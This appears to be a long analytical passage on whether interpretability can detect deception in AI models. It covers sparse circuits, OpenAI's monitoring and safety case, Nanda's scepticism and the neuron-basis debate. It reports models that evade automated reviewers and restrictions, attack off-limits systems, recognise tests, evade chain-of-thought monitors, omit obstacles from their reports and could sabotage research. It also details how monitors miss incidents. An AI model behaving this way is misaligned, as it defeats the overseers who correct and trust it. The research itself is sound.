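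A year later OpenAI's researchers used autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can become malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and looked for features that had become more active. In ordinary text, one of these features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced the misalignment. Retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to make it behave well.

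This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and bad behaviour, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed too. It also suggested that developers could monitor the feature for early warning that training was going wrong. But the researchers found the feature by comparing a model they knew to be bad with one they took to be good, and an auditor who has only one model and doesn't know whether it is good or bad can't make that comparison.

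### Training a network that people can read

Most interpretability research tries to untangle a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead tried to train models that were less tangled from the start. In an ordinary, "dense" network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a concept can be spread over many neurons. Limiting each neuron to a few dozen connections makes it harder to spread a concept out, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

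The researchers trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a fully connected model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks that each require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

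For each task they pruned the model to the smallest part that could still do the job. They treated the model as a graph. A node is a neuron, or one of the channels through which layers pass information, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. Every node *i* received a number τᵢ that works as a switch, so that its activation *x*ᵢ becomes

*x*ᵢ′ = H(τᵢ) · *x*ᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · *m*ᵢ

H is 1 when τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and *m*ᵢ is the node's average activation on ordinary training text. A node that is switched off therefore stays at its average and carries no information about the particular input. The researchers adjusted the switches to lower both the task error and the size of the circuit, without changing the model's weights.

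Finally, the researchers counted the edges left in each circuit and averaged the counts across the tasks. At the same accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text about equally well.

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another whose sign depends on the kind of mark. A later layer uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began and copies the second's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model chooses. The model still does the task almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit is frozen, but its performance collapses when the researchers delete only the circuit.

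Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model responds to every opening bracket and averages that response over all the tokens so far. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The researchers predicted that long lists would cause errors, and they did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the researchers had learned something about models they had not analysed.

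The results come from easy cases, though. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked out each one by hand in about a day. They concede that a circuit's size is only a proxy for whether anybody understands it. The factor of 16 applies to tasks with two possible answers, and the gain may not be as large for something as diffuse as deception.

The cost of sparse models is a more basic obstacle. Gao, posting as leogao (2025) on the forum LessWrong, called them extremely expensive to train and run, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever use the method directly to pretrain frontier models. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team has not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

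One of the team's two ways round this is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. During training, the researchers run mixtures of the two models and penalise any departure from the dense model's predictions. The sparse model could then serve as a readable copy of the dense one. The results are preliminary, and a copy that matches the original's predictions on ordinary text might still differ from it in the rare cases an auditor cares about.

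The other is to settle for a smaller model. Gao hopes eventually to produce a moderately sized one that people can interpret completely, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He thinks such a model would help enormously in developing a general theory of cognition.

A 2026 follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, extends the 2023 neuron experiment to single weights. Its method has a language model write a short account of when a given weight matters, then checks the account on fresh data. It succeeded for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5 to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained.

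Gao defended the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, as Google DeepMind's team was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. He argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. He compares this to finding a bug with a debugger instead of print statements, since a programmer using a debugger may discover mistaken assumptions he didn't know he was making. He also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a lot from today's models, and that developers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working.

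Nanda's team would reply that very partial understanding has already produced useful results, and that a programme with no prospect of reaching frontier models must show that its lessons carry over. The bracket example is slight evidence that the lessons can carry over. Neither argument affects what OpenAI can claim about a model it is releasing now, because no circuit of this kind has yet explained a behaviour that matters for safety. On the scale of reliance used here, sparse circuits are research only.

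### What OpenAI offers as evidence of safety

*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced OpenAI's sparse models, also sets out the company's view of interpretability. OpenAI counts reading a model's chain of thought as a form of interpretability, which most researchers in the field would not. It considered chains of thought immediately useful because they seemed informative about behaviour such as deception, but warned that relying on them entirely would be brittle. In its view, mechanistic interpretability makes fewer assumptions and could in principle justify more confidence, but it had been less useful so far, and explaining complex behaviour from single weights takes many steps.

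Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may use any kind of evidence to show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

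The rule for Critical models became relevant in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation and OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might be its first to reach Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI later reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into a working attack on the computer running it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes three safeguards. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security measures limit what a model can reach.

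In a safety case, OpenAI's three safeguards become claims that the model is disposed to behave well, that people would notice if it did not, and that it could do limited damage before they stepped in. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan includes close equivalents of all three claims. It also includes an argument from understanding a model well enough to certify it, which OpenAI's safeguards lack. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not supply that argument for a model release.

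OpenAI relies more on training a model to behave well than on containing or monitoring it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever for avoiding harm in a large public release and says there is "no substitute for this". Monitoring gives visibility and an extra layer of protection, but a monitor acts after a model has begun to misbehave, which is a reason to want good behaviour first. However, this makes OpenAI's case for safety depend most on the claim that the model is aligned, which is the hardest to verify from outside the model.

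Containment requires the least insight into the model, because a barrier works the same way whatever the model represents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused much of its research computing, isolated model-written code more strongly, and redesigned its network controls so that one breach alone would not open a route to the internet. It also encrypts stored copies of Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. These barriers suit training better than release, because customers want a model that can use their files and accounts.

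### The alignment evidence for Astra

OpenAI supports the claim about Astra's alignment with behavioural tests, which mostly compare Astra with the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the first three tests in the table without the safeguards that the model has in normal use.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
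| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left by other agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have learned them. It designed the planted-system test after the Hugging Face attack and says it did not train Astra on copies of it. These precautions address the concern that a model has trained on its tests, but not the concern that it recognises when it is being tested.

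In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a reasonable check on suspicion that a model expresses, but it cannot correct for unexpressed suspicion, which Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading activations.

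Outside testers faced the same limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra said it was aware of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra through simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this had influenced the model's actions.

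Researchers could test this with a steering experiment like the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4.7, suppressing the model's representation of being in a simulation and seeing whether the attacks stopped. The method has the weaknesses described earlier, but it intervenes on the suspected cause. OpenAI instead has another model read the chain of thought and judge whether suspicion shaped the behaviour, and the company acknowledges that this judgement is not causal evidence.

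OpenAI graded the tasks in the last row of the table with a monitor that judges the model's chain of thought, and it reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. The effect is probably small for actions such as deleting a customer's data, which are evident without the reasoning. It could be larger for overstated confidence or an undisclosed decision to do a task badly. OpenAI changed its account of the tests six days after release to stress that an absence of failures does not establish reliability.

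### Where OpenAI reads activations

OpenAI's clearest use of white-box evidence is in the monitoring system it described in August. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces. They pass anything concerning to automated investigators, which use much more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

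OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and for every internal use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. As at Google, classifiers that need little computing power check all the traffic, and only a small share gets the reading that needs more.

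If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, the system can't catch any incident the classifiers miss. As a hypothetical example, if the classifiers flagged 90% of real incidents and the investigators recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 81%, and better investigators could raise that to at most 90%. OpenAI gave no error rates for the classifiers when it announced them.

OpenAI has also tested a new monitor that can pause the sessions of models working for long periods on their own. To do this, it reran a small set of earlier cases in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. Replaying known incidents is a sound test of whether a monitor would have caught them, but it is less informative about new kinds of misbehaviour.

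The Astra system card, published two weeks after the August post, lists "activation monitoring" among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI is still investigating. This is consistent with the August post if the classifiers only select cases for closer review and that review still consists of reading text. OpenAI's description of what Astra's production monitor sees includes the inputs, the chain of thought, the model's actions and their results, but not activations. The shorter *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra concludes that OpenAI needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

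| Claim | Main evidence | Role of internal evidence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra is better aligned than its predecessor | Tests of behaviour and simulated use, partly judged from written reasoning | None | Research only |
| OpenAI would notice misbehaviour in time to act | Automated investigators and staff who read actions and reasoning | Activation classifiers select cases to investigate | Supporting |
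| A model could do little damage during training | Isolation, network controls and security tests | None | Research only |

The middle row should be rated "supporting" for the same reason as Google's probes, because OpenAI could do without the classifiers but doing so would cost much more. The claim they support is secondary in OpenAI's argument, so OpenAI would probably have decided to release Astra even without them.

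### GPT-6.2 and the risk of corrupted research

OpenAI held back Astra's first planned update, GPT-6.1, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting what it had done. These findings about behaviour were enough to stop the release. OpenAI released the replacement on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

According to thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI reports that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Thezvi doubts that this will last and sees no plan to reverse the trend.

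GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up AI research. One danger OpenAI describes is that such a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, by altering evaluation code, producing unsuitable training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. OpenAI notes that these actions may look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm.

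This is a hard case for all three safeguards. Isolation does not help, because the model is supposed to do research that people will use. Its actions look like ordinary work to a monitor, and its written reasoning adds little if it leaves out the motive. Evidence of what the model represented internally when it made the change would distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, but OpenAI's published argument does not yet use such evidence.

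## Whether interpretability can reliably detect deception

Internal evidence can separate sabotage from an honest mistake only if researchers interpret it correctly. In 2025 Neel Nanda argued that their interpretations will probably never be reliable enough to show that a highly advanced AI is not deceiving people. Amodei's essay prompted him to write, and he was criticising a view he used to hold.

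### Nanda's case against high reliability

Nanda rejects the argument that anyone who needs to know whether a model is honest must look inside it. The reasoning is that a capable, deceptive model can pass behavioural tests by saying whatever its testers want to hear, while faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have this weakness, but he thinks people who reason this way treat the flaws of those tests as fundamental and assume that interpretability has no flaws as deep.

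Nanda originally framed his essay as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After a closer reading, he added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. They still disagree about the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and Nanda stood by his reasons for doubting it.

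One reason interpretability may not reliably detect deception is that the tools miss things, as Google DeepMind's experiments with autoencoders showed. Nanda suspects that models combine a tidy structure, which researchers can find, with a long tail of rough rules, special cases and half-learned habits, which they mostly can't. He guesses that an important ability such as deception is in the tidy part, but he isn't sure. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that to guarantee a model wasn't deceptive, researchers would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained part was too small to contain deception. He sees no realistic prospect of that.

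Researchers can also misread the features they find. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how features that seemed crisp turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might activate on anything faintly religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no logical connection to God. If a feature labelled "deceit" were equally vague, an auditor relying on it could get a false alarm from a detective story and miss a real lie.

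These errors are hard to catch because nobody has the correct answer to check against. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model reported different results. The usual summary scores don't show which team is right, and they often can't distinguish features a model learned in training from those an autoencoder would also find in a network with random weights.

The hardest problem is showing that a model is not deceptive. Researchers can get good evidence that a model deceives by finding a mechanism for deception and confirming that changing it changes the model's behaviour. But if they find no such mechanism, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before a failure to find deception counted as evidence that there was none. He thinks high-stakes uses would require far more understanding than current methods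 can provide, so he is more hopeful about using interpretability to detect deception than to rule it out.

He also worries about how well the methods will work on future models. Most of the best results come from toy or outdated models, and scaling the methods up would probably take a lot of work by AI systems, which is another source of error. A clever enough model might also learn to organise its computation so that the available tools can't read it.

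Nanda holds these views with less confidence than the list suggests. He is forecasting research, and he says he cannot predict what would happen if thousands of AI systems worked on interpretability at once. He is also applying a very high standard, tentatively defining "high reliability" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is talking about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He doesn't think behavioural tests can meet that standard either. In the interview he compared meeting it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

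### A portfolio of imperfect methods

He instead proposes using several methods that each catch some of what the others miss. Interpretability provides monitoring probes that need little compute, ways to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, and hypotheses about odd behaviour that researchers can check by other means.

The behavioural methods in the collection include more than asking a model questions. Testers can ask many copies of a model the same question, with no way for the copies to coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers. They can edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested, then let it continue. They can also stage a tempting opportunity to misbehave, or train a copy of the model to be more forthcoming.

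Nanda thinks interpretability can help detect deception even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an enormous success and now sees a high chance of it being a moderate one.

### Replies to Nanda

I think the best reply is that behavioural tests and interpretability fail for different reasons. A deceptive model behaves so as to pass, so errors in a behavioural test tend to make it look safer than it is. Errors in an autoencoder or a probe are mostly accidents, because nothing has yet pushed the model to cause them. Interpretability can therefore be more informative than a behavioural test even when it is less precise.

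Google DeepMind's work on harmful prompts gives this some support. Jailbreaks often stopped the model from refusing, but Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours that the model still represented the request as harmful. The attack had broken the link between recognising harm and refusing, so a probe that read an earlier stage of the computation could still work. The researchers' probe caught nearly all such prompts, though Nanda warned that the figure would impress people more than it should. The probe detected harmful requests from users, not harmful aims in the model. Attackers had also had little chance to practise against probes, and when Google later rewrote attacks to evade detection, its probes missed many of them.

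The reply therefore holds only while nobody trains or selects models on what the tools find. This is why Amodei wants to keep interpretability as a test set, and it means the reliability of the evidence depends on how the developer behaves as well as on the quality of the method.

Another reply is that an auditor may be able to look for signs that a model is honest instead of proving that deception is absent. Suppose researchers could trace how a model produces statements about its own work, and found that the statements follow from whatever the model represents as true. That would be evidence of honesty, and finding it would not require searching the whole network for a lie. But it would cover only the statements they traced, and a model that is honest in routine reports may have a separate mechanism for the rare case where lying would benefit it.

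Another worry is that a very capable model could deceive using concepts that humans lack. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about one case in which researchers recovered such concepts. They extracted them from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions, using positions that the program could solve and the grandmasters could not. He knows of no other example. The work took a lot of effort, and he thinks chess is easier than most subjects.

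The remaining reply is that developers need to trust the next generation of models well before they need to trust a superintelligence. If they can establish that early systems are not sabotaging them, those systems could help check their successors. Nanda thinks this might work but says he doesn't know. This approach would make modest reliability much more valuable now, although an undetected failure in an early generation would carry over into every later check.

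### What a second test adds

An example with invented numbers can make the claim that different mistakes matter exact. Of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed because they have a hidden bad objective, so a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being flawed. A behavioural audit catches 60 of the 100 and never raises a false alarm. The 940 models that pass include 40 flawed ones, so a model that passes still has about a 4.3% chance of being flawed.

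The developer then gives every model that passed the first test a white-box test, which also has no false alarms. The table shows what passing the second test would mean for each of five white-box tests.

| White-box test | Flawed models caught, of the 40 the audit missed | Chance that a model passing both is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches only what the audit already catches | 0 | 4.3% |
| Catches 70% of all flawed models, including every one the audit catches | 10 | 3.2% |
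| Catches 70%, independently of the audit | 28 | 1.3% |
| Catches 30%, all of them missed by the audit | 30 | 1.1% |
| Catches 99%, independently of the audit | 39.6 on average | 0.04% |

The test that catches 30% of flawed models is more useful here than the independent one that catches 70%, because every flaw it finds is new. And a test that finds the same 60 models as the audit adds nothing at all, however impressive its methods. In general, the chance that remains is

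*p* *m*₁ *m*₂ / (*p* *m*₁ *m*₂ + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the initial chance of a flaw, *m*₁ is the share of flawed models that the audit misses, and *m*₂ is the share of those missed models that the white-box test misses as well. The white-box test's overall detection rate does not appear in the formula. It is a good guide to *m*₂ only if the two tests fail independently.

There are reasons to expect that the audit and the white-box test often won't fail independently. Activations exist only for the text a model processes, so if a hidden objective depends on a situation the auditors never create, neither the behaviour nor the activations will show it. Auditors also tend to look inside the model where its behaviour has already seemed odd. And some flaws are harder to find by any method. Suppose half of the 100 flawed models have flaws that are easy to find, and each test catches 95% of them.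 In the other half, the audit catches 25% and the white-box test 45%. Overall the tests still catch 60% and 70%, and within each half they fail independently. About 21 flawed models pass both tests, compared with 12 if the tests were fully independent, and a model that passes both has a 2.3% chance of being flawed.

The best case for treating interpretability as independent of behavioural audits is a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. A behavioural audit could miss this, but the recognition may be visible in the activations, as Anthropic found in some of its models.

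A real white-box test would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, the developer would have 45 sound models under suspicion alongside the 28 flawed ones that the independent 70% test caught, with no simple way to tell them apart. The result also depends on the share of models that were flawed at the outset. If half were flawed, a model that passed the same audit and the same independent 70% test would have a nearly 11% chance of being flawed. The developer cannot learn that initial share from either test.

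To reduce the remaining chance of a flaw to one in a thousand, close to the level Nanda has in mind, the white-box test would have to catch nearly 98% of the flawed models that the audit missed. No one has shown a detection rate close to this for deception.

### Measuring whether a method detects most problems

A company that claimed to detect "most model problems" would have to say in advance which kinds of problem it meant and report a detection rate for each. It would need a set of models with known flaws, mixed with sound ones so that it could count false alarms, and investigators who did not know which were which. The investigators would have to choose their methods before seeing the models. Most importantly, the company would have to report how many flaws its white-box methods found that its behavioural audit had missed.

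A test of whether interpretability reliably detects deception would also need many models. Investigators who find the flaw in 9 models out of 9 can say with 95% confidence only that their true detection rate is above about 70%. To claim a rate above 99% with the same confidence, they would need to find it in 299 out of 299. The cases would have to differ, because 299 variants of one planted flaw mostly repeat the same test.

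Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, but a method ecologists use to count animals can give an estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model and another team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's flaws, so if it found two-thirds of all the flaws, the model has about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. However, if the teams use similar tools and notice the same easy flaws, 14 might be on both lists. The estimate then drops to about 21, which is the number the teams have already found, so no flaws seem to remain. The method works only if the teams tend to miss different flaws, the same condition as in the example with two tests.

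Researchers test their methods mostly on models they have made flawed on purpose, such as Anthropic's hidden-objective model. Success on these models may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own, partly because researchers usually plant a flaw through brief, narrow training that changes little else. An investigator who compares the model before and after that training has few differences to search. Ordinary training changes almost everything, so the same comparison would turn up the flaw along with everything else the model has learned.

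People also plant flaws that they can describe in a sentence. A natural flaw might be a loose collection of habits with no single concept behind it, which would put it in Nanda's long tail. Planting a flaw doesn't usually push the model to evade interpretability tools, but a company that used such tools throughout months of training might unintentionally create that pressure.

Some unplanted flaws could instead be easier to detect than planted ones. A flaw that developed over a long period of training might affect the model in many situations and leave more traces than one that researchers added quickly. Nobody knows whether scores on planted flaws overestimate or underestimate how well a method detects unplanted ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the scores can't correct the error.

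Models often learn to cheat on tasks in ordinary training, without anyone planting the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking, and people can frequently confirm it by reading the code the model wrote, which gives them a known answer to check detection methods against. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this cheating, and probes that detect it. Goodfire is a start-up that sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Detecting that a model is cheating on a task is also different from detecting an aim it has never acted on.

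Older models could provide better test cases. If a developer discovered a fault only after release, its behavioural audit must have missed it, so the model belongs to the group for which *m*₂ has to be measured. Investigators who do not know about the fault could examine the model with current tools. The test would still leave out faults that nobody has discovered.

### Whether neurons mean one thing

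Nanda's doubts rest partly on the state of the tools. In the autumn of 2026, new evidence suggested that researchers had also been too pessimistic about the models themselves. On 15 October, Nick Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped establish the older view, including through OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain neurons with GPT-4.

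Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks mix unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

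He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. As training proceeds, a neuron's original function extends to related ones. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

He attributes part of the old confusion to poor network design. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he trained versions with later architectural improvements, without changing the size or the training data, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were.

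For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its loosest measure.

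If he is right, this matters for deception because neurons are the model's own parts, so studying them directly introduces no approximation error. An autoencoder leaves an unexplained remainder, where Nanda fears deception could hide. Cammarata also suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each neuron they explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He would rather explain the whole network first and then look for the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour than search for a single deception neuron.

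His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at every step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The experts' neurons therefore affect the model's predictions mostly through their occasional strong activations.

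They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, and checked the descriptions in three ways. A model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron, and write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These are good tests because the neuron's real activations provide a correct answer, which studies of autoencoder features usually lack. The 95% result comes from an easy comparison, though, since most random text is unrelated to what the neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

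### The sceptics' case

The jump from 1.7% to 90% greatly overstates the change. As thezvi points out, the two figures do not measure the same thing, because the models, the tools and the standard for a neuron having one job all differ. A better comparison uses GPT-2 XL for both. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons to have one main meaning. That is still a striking change, but an unknown part of it comes from modern AI tools and a new definition of a single meaning.

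Cammarata acknowledges that his figure for single-meaning neurons depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one accepts as a single meaning. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations also include other voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one meaning or several is a matter of judgement, and he warns against putting too much weight on the figure. Nanda objects that the judgement is too lenient. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

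He also thinks that describing each neuron would not be enough to describe the model. In his example for Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Most of these combinations never occur, but an auditor can't identify the important ones from a list of what each neuron means on its own. If 2 to 4% of the poles in a network of that size were unexplained, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and something could be hidden among them.

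Larger models may also be harder to interpret at each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep active per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with model size in the other three families that don't use mixture-of-experts, though by only 1.4 times in one of them.

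These researchers are little known and have not yet had much scrutiny. Their study doesn't test Cammarata's main claim, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. They plan a separate study of the 90% figure. But by their count, a transcript of 1,000 tokens would involve about 286 million neuron activations, so auditors would have to rely on AI systems to read almost all of them and to notice which combinations matter.

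Neurons also do only part of a language model's work, since attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers neurons fairly tractable already, but expects other methods to work better for attention and for the running vector that the layers pass along.

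Other specialists were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's refers to how the whole model produces its behaviour and Cammarata's to the main job of individual parts. Detecting deception reliably requires something closer to the whole-model understanding that Hilton describes. Dean Ball was enthusiastic, but acknowledged in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means.

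### Neurons as detectors

In November Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They first examined what neurons mean, looking at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the model's running vector, so its contribution always points along the same line. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, activates both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

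This independently supports part of Cammarata's claim. But an automated description of what activates the "John" neuron did not mention John, so an auditor who searched such descriptions for a worrying concept could miss a neuron that promotes it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether a model's existing neurons can detect harmful text, which takes no extra training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons whose descriptions and effects matched the kind of harmful text they wanted to find. These neurons generally detected it better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

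When developers already have examples of a danger, a trained probe is still the better detector, as Google DeepMind found when it compared probes with autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage when there are no examples. But whoever picks the neurons still has to say what to look for, which is difficult for a deceptive aim that nobody has thought of.

Shone and Dunlap's auditing method avoids that by comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested it on models with planted backdoors, models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods worked from the weights alone. This is promising for independence, because a method that uses only the weights does not need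 anyone to trigger the behaviour first. But the limit described earlier still applies, because all of these flaws came from narrow extra training on a model that was available for comparison.

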